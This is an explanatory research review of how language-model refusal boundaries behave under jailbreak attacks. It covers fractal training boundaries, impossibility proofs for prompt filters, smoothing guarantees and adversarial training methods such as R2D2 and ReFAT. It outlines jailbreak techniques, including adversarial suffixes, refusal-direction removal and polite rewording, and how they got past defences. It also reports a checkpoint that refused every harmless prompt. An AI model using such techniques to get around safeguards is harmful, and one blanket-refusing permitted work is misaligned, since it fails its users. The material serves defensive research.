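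The boundary again looked intricate at several magnifications, but its dimension varied by region. It was between 1.96 and 1.98 in one region, about 1.8 in a second and between 1.54 and 1.58 in a third. As a check, the same counting method gave the correct dimension for a fractal whose dimension is known.

These numbers are harder to interpret than Sohl-Dickstein's because Torkamandi used a stricter definition of convergence. For instance, the average loss late in training had to be below 0.4, so a stable run that settled at 0.41 counted as a failure. Part of the measured boundary may therefore separate good runs from mediocre ones. Ordinary fluctuations in the loss could also push runs across the threshold almost at random, which would raise the dimension toward 2.

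Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained an even smaller transformer with plain gradient descent at 56 learning rates. In one of three repetitions, training diverged at a learning rate of 1.68 but worked at 2.47, which rules out a single cutoff. Farid notes that 56 points are too few to measure a fractal dimension.

Farid lists the fractal boundary of transformers trained with Adam as an open problem. Torkamandi's experiment partly answers it for one small model. Researchers do not know how the dimension changes with depth, or whether the pattern holds in models with billions of weights and the learning-rate schedules developers use. Training a large language model 17 million times would cost too much, so the answer will probably have to come from small models or sparser sampling.

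### From training runs to a single reply

All of these boundaries lie in the space of training settings, not among prompts or activations. Runaway growth also has no counterpart in refusal, since both a refusal and an answer are ordinary text, but a boundary can be fractal without it. Newton's method for solving equations can reach different solutions from different starting points. The starting points that lead to the same solution form a basin, and the boundaries between basins are often fractal even though every solution is finite. In principle, a model with one basin for refusal and another for compliance could also have a fractal boundary between them.

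A bigger obstacle is that a forward pass, the single run of a prompt through a model's layers, has few steps. In the folding example, k steps create no detail finer than 3^(−k), so three steps leave only eight pieces. A language model has perhaps 30 to 100 layers, while training repeats its update hundreds or thousands of times. Even 500 training steps can't create endless detail, but they allow far more of it than a forward pass does.

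The amount of stretching in a real model gives a rough idea of how much detail is possible. Farid measured how much a small change to an activation grows, in the direction that grows most, between the first and last layers of two small Pythia models. In the 12-layer model, the growth rate averaged 0.58 per layer, for a total growth factor of e^(12 × 0.58), or about 1,050. The total was similar in the 6-layer model. If detail depends on stretching, a forward pass through these models could produce detail across perhaps three orders of magnitude, compared with more than ten in the maps of training. Stretching may be stronger near a refusal boundary, where Farid did not measure it.

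Each layer also has its own weights, so a forward pass doesn't repeat one fixed rule, but this doesn't rule out a fractal. Training on small random batches changes the rule at every step too, and Sohl-Dickstein was surprised to find that the fine structure remained.

It is less clear whether the layers fold activations in the right way. The earlier toy model of plateaus, in which each layer replaces s with 3s² − 2s³, stretches the gaps around 0.5 but never folds, so its boundary remains the single point 0.5 however many layers it has. A real network can fold as well as stretch. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) showed that deep networks can turn exponentially curved surfaces among their inputs into flat ones in their hidden layers. A flat refusal boundary in a late layer could therefore correspond to a very curved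 one in an earlier layer, but a very curved surface is not necessarily a fractal.

Text generation is a closer match to training, because the model feeds each new token back into itself and may do so thousands of times. In many chat models, the first few tokens determine whether the reply is a refusal, so few of those repetitions affect the outcome. A reasoning model can generate many more tokens before the outcome is determined, which makes it a better place to look for fine structure. With random sampling, however, the boundary depends on the refusal probability R(x), which averages over many possible replies and would tend to blur the detail produced by any one sequence of sampled tokens.

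### What would show that a refusal boundary is fractal

Box-counting needs distances that can shrink without limit, so it can't apply directly to prompts, which are discrete. It could apply to a plane through activation space, for example one that contains the activations of a refused prompt and an answered one.

Counting boxes would take a very large number of runs. An easier test is to shift many activations near the boundary by a random amount of size ε, count how often the decision changes, and repeat with smaller shifts. In any number of dimensions, the share of decisions that change falls in proportion to ε if the boundary is smooth, and more slowly if it is fractal. If shifts of size 1 change 8% of decisions, shifts of size 0.1 would change about 0.8% with a smooth boundary, but about 2.8% if the share scales as ε^0.45.

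The pattern would have to hold over several orders of magnitude in scale, and two sources of error could imitate it. The first is noise in the labels, which makes points near the boundary switch sides by chance, however small the shift. Always picking the most probable token would reduce this noise, as would replacing the judge with a direct measure such as the log-odds of refusal at the start of the reply. The second is rounding, which can decide a near-tie between two tokens. Repeating the test at higher numerical precision would show whether the detail comes from the model or from rounding.

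No published study appears to have tested whether refusal boundaries are fractal. Farid reviewed about 200 papers on language models as dynamical systems and found none that tests for a fractal boundary in the forward pass or in text generation. Some related work reports fractals in other objects. For instance, *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* gives language a fractal dimension of about 1.41. That number describes how a sequence computed from text fluctuates, and has no connection to where a model refuses.

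### Whether small changes in training can change a patch

Fractal training boundaries could matter for refusal indirectly, because many patches are training runs. If tiny differences in training lead to different models, two runs of the same patch could leave different gaps.

*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) provides the best evidence for this kind of sensitivity. It distinguishes "skinny" fractal boundaries, which have no area, from "fat" ones. Sohl-Dickstein's boundaries are skinny, so most training settings are safely on one side, and measuring them more precisely eventually shows which. In the fat case, the region of starting points that lead to one outcome is "riddled", meaning that every point in it has neighbours, however close, that lead to another outcome.

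Ly and Gong showed that training a network with only four weights meets the known conditions for riddling, and measured an uncertainty exponent of 0.080. At that exponent, halving the chance of a different outcome would take almost 10,000 times more precision in the starting weights.

They then trained about 500,000 larger networks. Their main example was a 12-layer image classifier trained on handwritten digits, half of them deliberately mislabeled. The exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude. Changing the starting weights by the smallest amount the computer could store changed the outcome 47.7% of the time. This also happened on hardware that gives identical results every time, so random computing errors were not the cause.

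An "outcome" here means a particular set of units that stopped working during training. Two networks can have different outcomes but behave alike, and behavior is what matters for a patch. Ly and Gong found that pairs of nearly identical runs gave different predictions on about 2.9% of inputs, and that starting the runs closer together did not reduce this figure. They saw similar patterns in other setups, including the language model BERT and the optimizer AdamW, a variant of Adam. The results for the larger networks are consistent with riddling but do not prove it.

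A difference of that size could matter for safety. Suppose two runs of the same patch each leave 30 of 1,000 attacks working, and the two models disagree on 30 attacks. Then 15 attacks work on both models, and each model is also vulnerable to 15 that fail on the other. Both have an attack success rate of 3%, so comparing the rates would not reveal the difference. An attack that works on one model has only an even chance of working on the other.

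There are reasons to expect actual patches to be less sensitive. Ly and Gong found that lower learning rates made training reproducible but usually lowered performance somewhat, and developers often fine-tune with low learning rates. A patch also starts from a trained model, and networks tend to be most sensitive early in training. But a small change in the weights is enough to move prompts close to the refusal boundary to the other side.

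Neither Ly and Gong nor the other researchers on fractal training studied refusal. A direct test would be to repeat one patch many times with smaller and smaller changes to its learning rate or starting weights, then count how many held-out attacks switch from refused to answered or back. If the count shrinks as the changes do, the patch is reproducible. If it levels off, as happened with the image classifier, safety results from one run would apply fully only to the exact weights the developer tested, and even routine retraining would require a new search for attacks.

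## Proofs that some filters must leave gaps

Instead of retraining a model, a developer can put a filter in front of it. Testing can reveal gaps in a filter but can't show that none are left, so some researchers have studied mathematically whether a filter could catch everything, and have proved that certain kinds can't. How much these proofs matter in practice depends on their assumptions and on how large the gaps are.

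### Filters that rewrite prompts

Some filters rewrite a suspicious prompt into a safe one before the model sees it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, represent such a filter as a function D that turns a prompt x into a prompt D(x). A score f(x) measures how harmful the model's behavior is on x. A prompt is safe if f(x) is below a fixed threshold τ and unsafe if f(x) is above it. Their basic theorem has four assumptions:

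- The space of prompts is connected, which means that it is all in one piece. It is also Hausdorff, which means that any two different points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap.
- The score f is continuous, so it has no sudden jumps, and both safe and unsafe prompts exist.
- The filter D is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- The filter leaves every safe prompt exactly as it was.

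Under these assumptions, at least one prompt z satisfies f(z) = τ and D(z) = z. The filter leaves z unchanged, so it cannot bring every score below τ. The proof has three steps.

1. The safe set has a limit point z that is not itself safe. Because f is continuous, every safe prompt has a neighbourhood of other safe prompts. If the safe set also contained all its limit points, it would be a separate piece of the space, cut off from the unsafe prompts. A connected space has no separate pieces.
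2. The score at z is exactly τ. Safe prompts come as close to z as we like, and they all score below τ, so by continuity f(z) is at most τ. But z is not safe, so f(z) is at least τ.
3. The filter leaves z unchanged. In a space with distances, take a sequence of safe prompts that approaches z. The filter doesn't change them, so their rewrites also approach z. By continuity, the rewrites approach D(z) as well. A sequence cannot approach two different points, so D(z) = z.

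The gap can be tiny. Suppose the prompts are the points from 0 to 1, the score of x is x itself, and τ is 0.5. A filter could leave the lower half alone and reflect the upper half, turning x into 1 − x, so that 0.7 becomes 0.3. Every unsafe prompt then becomes safe, and only 0.5 stays at the threshold.

Reflection fails if the unsafe prompts form a pocket with safe prompts on both sides, say between 0.4 and 0.6. The filter must leave both ends of the pocket in place, and a continuous function that starts at 0.4 and ends at 0.6 takes every value in between. The filter therefore still maps some prompt to the most harmful one in the pocket. Standard results in topology extend this to ball-shaped pockets in any number of dimensions, so a continuous filter can do much better when the unsafe region is a half-space than when it is a set of enclosed pockets.

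Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version in which the filter may reword safe prompts as long as their scores stay the same. If those scores may change by up to ε, some prompt at the threshold still has a score of at least τ − ε after filtering. They checked their theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. This check shows that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real filters.

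### When the gap is more than a point

Two stronger results limit what the filter can do near z. Suppose that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the filter moves two prompts at most K times as far apart as they were. The rewrite of x is then within K × dist(x, z) of z, so its score satisfies

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK × dist(x, z).

Close to z, the filter can push scores only slightly below the threshold, but any score below the threshold counts as safe. In the reflection example, L and K are both 1, so the prompt 0.7 must score at least 0.3 after filtering, and it scores exactly 0.3.

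The strongest result shows that, under a further assumption, some prompts stay strictly unsafe after filtering. Let ℓ be the fastest rate at which the score changes between a prompt and its rewrite. The filter moves x by at most (K + 1) × dist(x, z), so it can lower the score by at most ℓ(K + 1) × dist(x, z). If the score rises from z at a rate greater than ℓ(K + 1) in some direction, a region with positive volume remains unsafe.

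For Llama 3 8B, Bhatt and colleagues estimated a slope of about 5. For a hypothetical filter, they took ℓ to be about 1 and set K to 1. At a distance of 0.1 from z in the steep direction, a prompt scores 0.5 above the threshold. The filter can lower that score by at most 0.2, so the prompt stays at least 0.3 above the threshold.

This further assumption is demanding because it depends on the filter as well as the model. A filter that moves prompts in the direction that lowers the score fastest can have an ℓ equal to L, and the condition then fails because the slope can never exceed L. The result therefore applies mainly to filters that move prompts in directions that do little to lower the score.

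The experiments don't test the theorem much further. On a grid of 82 cells, each a group of prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the main test used a filter that changes nothing, so all 66 unsafe cells stayed unsafe. Another test moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction of steepest descent. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and they did. Filters that could jump across the grid left three unsafe cells with a reach of five cells and none with a reach of eight. Those filters are not continuous, so this does not contradict the theorem.

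### How far the theorem reaches

Real prompts are strings of tokens, and separate strings do not form a connected set, so a filter can replace each unsafe prompt with a safe one. Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of observed scores can be extended to a continuous score on a connected space. That is true, but the point z may then lie between real prompts and correspond to no text. A continuous filter that maps a connected space to text must also always output the same text, because any change from one string to another is a jump. The theorem therefore fits filters that adjust vectors inside a system better than filters that rewrite words.

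A second theorem applies directly to finite sets. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and never gives two prompts the same rewrite, it cannot make any unsafe prompt safe. If it turned an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt s, then u and s would have the same rewrite, because the filter also leaves s unchanged. *Discrete Impossibility*, a companion page to the paper, concludes that a complete filter must destroy information, so any system that detects or logs attacks has to run before the filter. This is useful advice, but the theorem is not much of an obstacle, because a filter can deliberately give many prompts the same rewrite by replacing every attack with one standard safe prompt.

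The main theorem also does not cover outright refusal. In the example on the line, a filter can leave every prompt below 0.5 alone and send all the others to 0. This filter is complete and leaves safe prompts unchanged, but it is discontinuous at 0.5. *Limitations & Counter-examples*, another companion page, lists blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters and safety training as outside the theorem's scope. Most deployed classifiers block prompts rather than rewrite them, so the theorem does not apply to them.

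Finally, a prompt exactly at the threshold may be harmless. If the model politely refuses at that score, the theorem is true but has no practical importance, and Bhatt and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with this in mind. GPT-5 Mini never scored above 0.50 in their measurements, so with the threshold at 0.50 there were no unsafe prompts and the theorem did not apply.

To block every prompt above the threshold, a filter must identify those prompts. The continuity theorem assumes the score is already known and does not cover how hard it is to compute.

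### Filters with less computing power than the model

Filters usually have to use less computing power than the model they guard. If a filter were as capable as the model, a developer could use it in place of the model, but would then have to make sure the filter was safe. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference in computing power can make perfect filtering impossible.

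Their main theorem concerns a filter that runs significantly faster than the model and must let harmless prompts through with high probability. Its builders may query the model while training it, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's weights when in use. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems quick to set but which take a chosen amount of computing time to solve, even with many processors. Cryptographers widely believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

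Under these assumptions, for any varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of prompts that make that model produce harmful output, such that no filter of this kind can tell the two sources apart. A second theorem covers filters on the model's output, including filters that use more computing power than the model. It applies where judging whether an answer is harmful is very hard.

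The theorem guarantees only that some model defeats every fast filter, not that every model does. Ball, Gluch and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They argue that the warning still applies generally, because weaknesses in cryptography that first looked artificial have later led to real attacks.

Quanta Magazine covered the work in December 2025 under the headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, which overstates the theorem. The article also describes a more practical result, in which Fairoze and colleagues used the difference in computing power to get forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots. This shows that the weakness is not confined to contrived models, but not that every filter has it.

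This proof covers only filters that work from outside the model, and the researchers conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. The proof does not rule out the filter that Zhao and colleagues built from a model's own harm signal, because that filter has such access.

### What a filter can guarantee

Proofs can also show that a filter has no gaps within a limited range. One method is randomized smoothing, in which a detector scores many randomly altered copies of a prompt and averages the scores. If an attacker changes only a few tokens, many of the altered copies no longer contain those changes, so the average can't change much.

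Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, calculated such guarantees for detectors that flag harmful prompts. In the simplest version, the software hides each token with probability β. Let p be the detector's average score on the altered copies of a harmful prompt, where 1 means harmful. Now an attacker replaces d tokens. With probability β^d, all d of them are hidden, and the copy looks the same as it would have without the attack. The other copies make up a share 1 − β^d of the total, so they can account for at most that much of p. The average score after the attack is therefore at least

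p − (1 − β^d).

If β = 0.1 and p = 0.9999, the average score is at least 0.9999 − 0.9 = 0.0999 after one replaced token, 0.0099 after two, 0.0009 after three, and zero after four. A detector that flags prompts with an average score above 0.5 thus has no guarantee against even one replaced token. A guarantee against three requires a threshold below 0.0009.

Chen, Wei and colleagues set the detector to flag a prompt if about one in 22,000 altered copies looks harmful, a threshold of 0.000046. With a variant that swaps tokens at random instead of hiding them, a detector based on GPT-4o had a guarantee against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens over 50 harmful requests. For Llama 3 8B, in a setting designed for suffixes, the average was 6.41. These figures depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average guarantee to zero in a test of several configurations without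 suffixes. The researchers chose the low threshold using harmless prompts from a chat benchmark, but did not separately measure its false alarm rate.

An average of two tokens is close to the limit for such short requests. If two tokens carry a request's harmful meaning, replacing both makes it harmless, and a good detector should then let it through. Based on the researchers' annotations, the average limit is 2.12 tokens.

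A guarantee that covers changes to two tokens does not cover free rewording, because a paraphrase can replace most of the tokens and keep the harmful intent. An attacker might, for example, change 12 tokens of a 20-token request. As with the paraphrases that change whether a model refuses, the number of edited words is a poor measure of the change in meaning.

Other guarantees are less well supported. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) points out that the guarantee for SmoothLLM, an early defense that randomly changes characters, assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. In tests, attacks instead became gradually less successful as more characters changed.

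The defense in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a majority vote over the model's responses to many random subsets of a prompt's tokens. The paper's condition for a guarantee seems too lenient. If each subset has 10 of 20 tokens and 60% of subsets lead to a refusal, the formula gives a guarantee against one changed token. But half of the subsets contain that token, and if they all switched from refusal to compliance, only 10% would still lead to a refusal. The defense did lower the success rate of one type of attack from 84.2% to 1.2% in tests, but this doesn't prove the guarantee.

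### Gaps that exist and gaps that attackers can find

A proof that a gap exists does not show that anyone can find it. Suppose one in a trillion random rewordings lands in one gap, and one in 50 lands in another. Both gaps exist, but an attacker who tries a million random rewordings has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the first and is almost certain to find the second.

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) constructed a classification task and a classifier that an attacker with unlimited computing power can fool about half the time with small changes to the input. They proved that an attacker with realistic computing power almost never succeeds, unless they can break standard cryptography. However, an earlier result that they cite shows that attackers can find small successful changes efficiently if the parts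 of an input are statistically independent and distance is the number of changed parts. The 2019 task is artificial, and words in a sentence are not independent, so neither result determines how hard it is to find gaps in a language model's filter.

How hard a gap is to find also depends on what the attacker knows. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with a filter that blocks improbable text. The defended model refused all 50 test requests when they searched for suffixes without using the filter, and none when the search took the filter into account. Against random token swaps, the same search did worse, and the model still refused 82% of requests. The researchers think the randomness mainly made good suffixes harder to find, and they don't take the result as evidence that working suffixes are rare. The search allowed suffixes of 20 tokens, which is long enough to make a harmful request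 look harmless to a detector.

The impossibility proofs do not settle this question for existing systems. Ball, Gluch and colleagues construct a model for which harmful prompts take little computation to generate, but that is because they designed it that way. Vassilev (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth, to argue that no guardrails can be fully robust. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, presented this in June 2026 as proof that AI can never be "completely unassailable using conventional security models". This result also concerns only whether gaps exist. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) likewise rules out a general guarantee of perfection, but shows that a monitor that can see and stop every action a program takes can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions.

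These proofs also do not show that a patch fails to generalize. In the example on the line, a developer who had seen only the attack at 0.7 could install the reflecting filter, which would also stop every other unsafe prompt. The point at 0.5 would still satisfy the theorem. Bhatt and colleagues come closest to a general limit on patches with a result about small changes. If a patch changes every score by at most ε, any prompt that scored more than ε above the threshold remains unsafe. This limits weak patches, but a stronger patch could still stop attacks that nobody has seen.

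## How adversarial training changes the control of refusal

Adversarial training can produce a stronger patch by attacking a model while training it to refuse. The attack can change the text of a prompt, as in R2D2, or suppress the refusal direction inside the model, as in ReFAT. Both methods lower attack success rates, but a lower rate can mean either that the refusal boundary is better placed or only that the model refuses more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

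### Training on a changing pool of attacks

Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, together with HarmBench. Training starts with a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with an adversarial suffix. At every step, the software picks eight of them and improves their suffixes against the current version of the model. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of three losses:

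- The away loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model begins the harmful answer that the suffix aims for.
- The toward loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gives a fixed refusal.
- The ordinary loss comes from supervised fine-tuning on harmless conversations.

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, the away loss is 2.3 and the toward loss is 3.0. If training changes p to 0.1 and q to 0.8, the losses fall to 0.11 and 0.22. Every 50 steps, the software resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied, so the model can't do well just by memorizing a fixed list of attacks.

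New suffixes made against the R2D2 model succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The improvement was smaller when another language model rewrote the request, and for other attacks unlike those used in training. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that general protection may require training on several kinds of attack.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". The same polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests. The harmful requests used in training were mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse commands. Standard ability tests missed this because they usually omit the chat template. Without it, the model behaved less like a chat assistant and refused less.

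### Following one model through training

*Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how such a model develops. It compares two 500-step training runs of the base version of Mistral 7B, one using ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations and the other using R2D2. Both runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

The researchers examined each run at steps 50, 100, 250 and 500. They also examined a reference checkpoint, the first at which the model refused reliably (step 30 for R2D2 and step 5 for ordinary fine-tuning). At each checkpoint, they replayed the same set of suffix attacks and measured how often the model refused safe XSTest prompts. At three R2D2 checkpoints, they also made new attacks for 400 harmful requests, using GCG, which searches for suffixes, and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts.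 The table gives rates as shares between 0 and 1.

| Step | R2D2: replayed suffixes | R2D2: adaptive suffixes | R2D2: adaptive AutoDAN | R2D2: safe prompts refused | Ordinary: replayed suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.000 | not tested | not tested | 1.000 | 0.640 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.000 | not tested | not tested | 1.000 | 0.570 |
| 250 | 0.035 | 0.415 | 0.158 | 0.664 | 0.588 |
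| 500 | 0.250 | 0.613 | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.578 |

At step 50, every attack failed, including the adaptive ones, but the model also refused every safe prompt. Three annotators found that it refused all 60 prompts in another harmless set, which covered tasks such as writing, reasoning and coding. The refusal region covered every prompt in these tests, so blocking every attack is not evidence that the boundary was better placed.

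Training may have reached this state because refusing everything makes both the away and toward losses small, and only the ordinary loss penalizes it. The model became more useful as training continued. By step 500, 87% of its replies to the 60 prompts were at least partly helpful and 25% were fully helpful, compared with 100% and 22% for the model from ordinary fine-tuning.

Subtracting the share of safe prompts that the model refused from the share of attacks that failed gives a simple score for comparing the checkpoints. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and one that stops every attack and answers every safe prompt scores 1. With replayed attacks, the R2D2 model scores 0 at steps 50 and 100, 0.30 at step 250 and 0.52 at step 500. It therefore got better at distinguishing attacks from safe prompts even as more attacks succeeded.

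R2D2 scores much lower against adaptive suffixes, with −0.08 at step 250 and 0.16 at step 500. At step 250, it refused safe prompts at a higher rate than it stopped these attacks. With replayed attacks, ordinary fine-tuning scores 0.35 at step 500, below R2D2's 0.52. Lan and colleagues did not run adaptive attacks on the ordinarily fine-tuned model, so the size of R2D2's real advantage is unknown.

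The adaptive success rate of 61.3% is also about ten times the 5.9% that Mazeika and colleagues measured. The two teams used nearly the same pool settings, but Lan and colleagues gave the away and toward losses half the weight of the ordinary loss, while the original method weights all three equally. Lan and colleagues also trained only added weights in the attention layers. Either choice could have weakened the defense, but no experiment has separated their effects.

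### From a late layer to an early one

Lan and colleagues then looked for the direction that best controlled refusal at each checkpoint. They computed differences in means between harmful and safe prompts at many layers and at the last five token positions, leaving out the final fifth of the layers. They rejected any direction whose removal changed the model's predictions on safe prompts too much, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

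KL = Σ P log(P/P′),

where P and P′ are a token's probabilities before and after the removal, and the sum runs over all tokens. The limit was an average of 0.10. For example, if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, changing them to 0.7 and 0.3 gives a divergence of 0.087, which is just acceptable.

They scored each remaining direction on how much adding it made the activations of safe prompts resemble those of harmful ones, and how much removing it did the reverse. They summed the two results, subtracted the KL divergence, and chose the direction with the highest score.

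In the R2D2 run, the best direction was at layer 24 at the reference checkpoint, layer 23 at step 50 and layer 24 at step 100. By step 250 it had moved to layer 0, the first of Mistral's 32 layers, and was still there at step 500. The best direction's score dropped from 1.84 at step 100 to 1.13 at step 250, so the new direction controlled refusal much more weakly. Directions in late layers may still have distinguished harmful prompts from safe ones, but by then removing them may have changed safe replies too much for those directions to pass the KL test.

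Moving the best direction to an early layer does not explain robustness, because ordinary fine-tuning had done the same by step 50, and about half of the replayed attacks succeeded on that model. In the R2D2 run, the move happened between steps 100 and 250, when helpful replies and successful attacks also returned. There are no full measurements between those steps, so we can't tell which change came first.

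Removing the new direction made the model refuse more, whereas ordinary chat models stopped refusing when Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction. When Lan and colleagues removed the layer-0 direction from the R2D2 model at step 500, refusal of safe prompts rose from 0.228 to 0.364, and the success of replayed attacks fell from 0.250 to 0.003. Removing the three main directions at that layer raised refusal of safe prompts to 0.968 and stopped every replayed attack. The share of harmless prompts that got at least partly helpful replies fell from 87% to 38%.

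Perhaps R2D2 had made refusal the model's default, and early activations carried information the model needed to answer. The drop in attack success may also be partly an artifact of replaying old attacks on a changed model.

The same test at step 50 shows why researchers should check the quality of replies as well as refusal rates. Removing three late-layer directions cut refusal of safe prompts from 1.000 to 0.000, but all the replies to the 60 harmless prompts were empty or nonsensical.

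### Effective rank and drift

R2D2 might have strengthened refusal by spreading it over more directions. To check, Lan and colleagues stacked the differences in means from all the candidate layers and positions into a matrix and computed its singular values σ_i, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The share belonging to direction i is q_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j², and the effective rank is

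exp(−Σ q_i log q_i).

The effective rank is 1 when a single direction holds the entire total, 2 when two directions hold equal shares, and 1.22 when their shares are 0.95 and 0.05. In both training runs, the effective rank stayed near 1.24, and one direction always held at least 95% of the total. These measurements therefore give no sign that R2D2 spread refusal over more directions.

However, they are weak evidence about the number of refusal mechanisms. The matrix contains only differences in means, which can miss other directions in a concept cone. The researchers also stacked the vectors at their original lengths. Activations are usually much longer in late layers than in early ones, so the late layers probably dominate the result, and a large change at layer 0 might hardly affect it.

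Training might also make a model more robust through drift, by turning the refusal directions away from where they started. Lan and colleagues used principal angles to compare the three main directions at each checkpoint with those at the reference checkpoint. The largest principal angle is 0 degrees if the two sets of directions span the same space, and 90 degrees if some direction in one space is perpendicular to everything in the other. By step 500 it was 42.6 degrees for R2D2 and 53.3 degrees for ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning produced more drift but a less robust model, so more drift does not by itself mean more robustness.

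The exact angles are weak evidence. One direction holds at least 95% of the total, so the second and third are small enough that noise could rotate them a long way. The two runs also used different reference checkpoints, and ordinary fine-tuning ran for 25 more steps, which gave it more room to drift.

All of these findings come from one 7-billion-parameter model, one random seed and five checkpoints per run. The general warning about early robustness is convincing for this run because the differences are large. The account of how control moved between layers needs to be checked with repeated runs, especially since Ly and Gong found that nearly identical training runs can have different outcomes.

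### Training without the refusal direction

R2D2 takes a lot of compute because it has to keep improving its attacks. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, replaced the search for attacks with a change to the model's activations. They first found that four types of successful attack on three chat models all moved activations against the refusal direction. Resetting the component along that direction to its average for the plain harmful requests made every type of attack much less successful.

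Their method, ReFAT, trains the model to refuse harmful requests while the software removes this direction from its activations. The loss is

L = ½ L_removed + ½ L_normal + L_harmless.

The first two terms measure how far the model is from giving the desired refusal, with and without the refusal direction removed. The third does the same for helpful replies to harmless prompts, without the removal. The refusal direction changes as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. By the researchers' count, ReFAT needs about 1,700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2.

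The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over three automatic judges. Each cell gives the rates for the original model, the model trained on the same data without removal, and the model trained with ReFAT, in that order.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes (GCG) | 27.1 / 28.3 / 13.3 | 63.5 / 57.5 / 16.6 | 61.4 / 54.7 / 11.6 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 29.9 / 29.1 / 11.5 | 69.7 / 43.4 / 21.8 | 38.4 / 29.5 / 8.8 |
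| Evolved readable prompts (AutoDAN) | 2.1 / 1.5 / 0.9 | 77.4 / 50.1 / 28.5 | 13.0 / 11.8 / 6.5 |
| Templates written by people | 7.1 / 7.2 / 5.5 | 72.9 / 15.3 / 6.5 | 26.2 / 9.9 / 9.9 |
| Removal of the refusal direction | 53.3 / 50.8 / 10.4 | 85.6 / 70.0 / 21.1 | 92.8 / 44.2 / 18.8 |

ReFAT's training data contained none of these attack prompts, so the first four rows measure protection against unseen attacks. The middle figures show how much of the benefit came from the data alone. Training on the data without removal barely changed the success rate of adversarial suffixes, while ReFAT cut it by at least half in every model. But on Gemma, the data alone accounted for the whole improvement against human-written templates.

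After ReFAT, the three models still answered 97.6%, 88.4% and 88.7% of held-out safe prompts from XSTest, at most 4 percentage points less than before, so the improvement did not come from blanket refusal. These rates may be somewhat inflated, because training included 150 other prompts from XSTest.

Yu and colleagues also trained an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B with R2D2 and found that adversarial suffixes succeeded 22.7% of the time. Published attack success rates for R2D2 on Mistral models range from 5.9% to 61.3%, so the result depends heavily on how the model is trained and tested.

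Some adversarial suffixes still worked on Llama 3 after ReFAT. Many led the model to reply in another language, such as Italian, or in very informal English. The researchers suspect that their refusal direction did not cover these cases because they computed it from prompts with little variety in language.

### What the two methods assume about geometry

R2D2 makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary in activation space. It samples adversarial prompts and relies on the model to generalize from them. It partially protects against attacks that don't resemble suffixes, which is more protection than we would expect from a set of separate pockets but less than from a single half-space.

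ReFAT assumes that attacks succeed mostly by lowering the component along one direction. If that holds, its training can cover attacks with very different wording, because it doesn't use the wording of any attack. It doesn't cover attacks that get around refusal in other ways, and the failures in Italian and informal English may be examples.

The two methods also changed over-refusal differently. In the R2D2 run, attack success and refusal of safe prompts moved in opposite directions after step 100, much as they would if a single threshold were moving. ReFAT reduced attack success with little increase in over-refusal, which moving a threshold alone would not normally do. The model trained with ReFAT probably learned to use other signs of harm when the main one was missing.

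### Recomputing the direction after training

A defense that still works after an attacker removes one direction may fail when the attacker computes and removes a new one. Suppose harmless prompts lie at (0, 0), harmful requests lie at (8, 1), and a model refuses when the two coordinates add up to at least 5. Removing the first coordinate moves the harmful requests to (0, 1), so the model answers them. Training could then move harmful requests to (8, 6), and the model would still refuse them with the first coordinate removed, because they would lie at (0, 6). But the difference between the harmful and harmless means would now point along (8, 6), and removing that direction would move the harmful requests to (0, 0), where the model answers.

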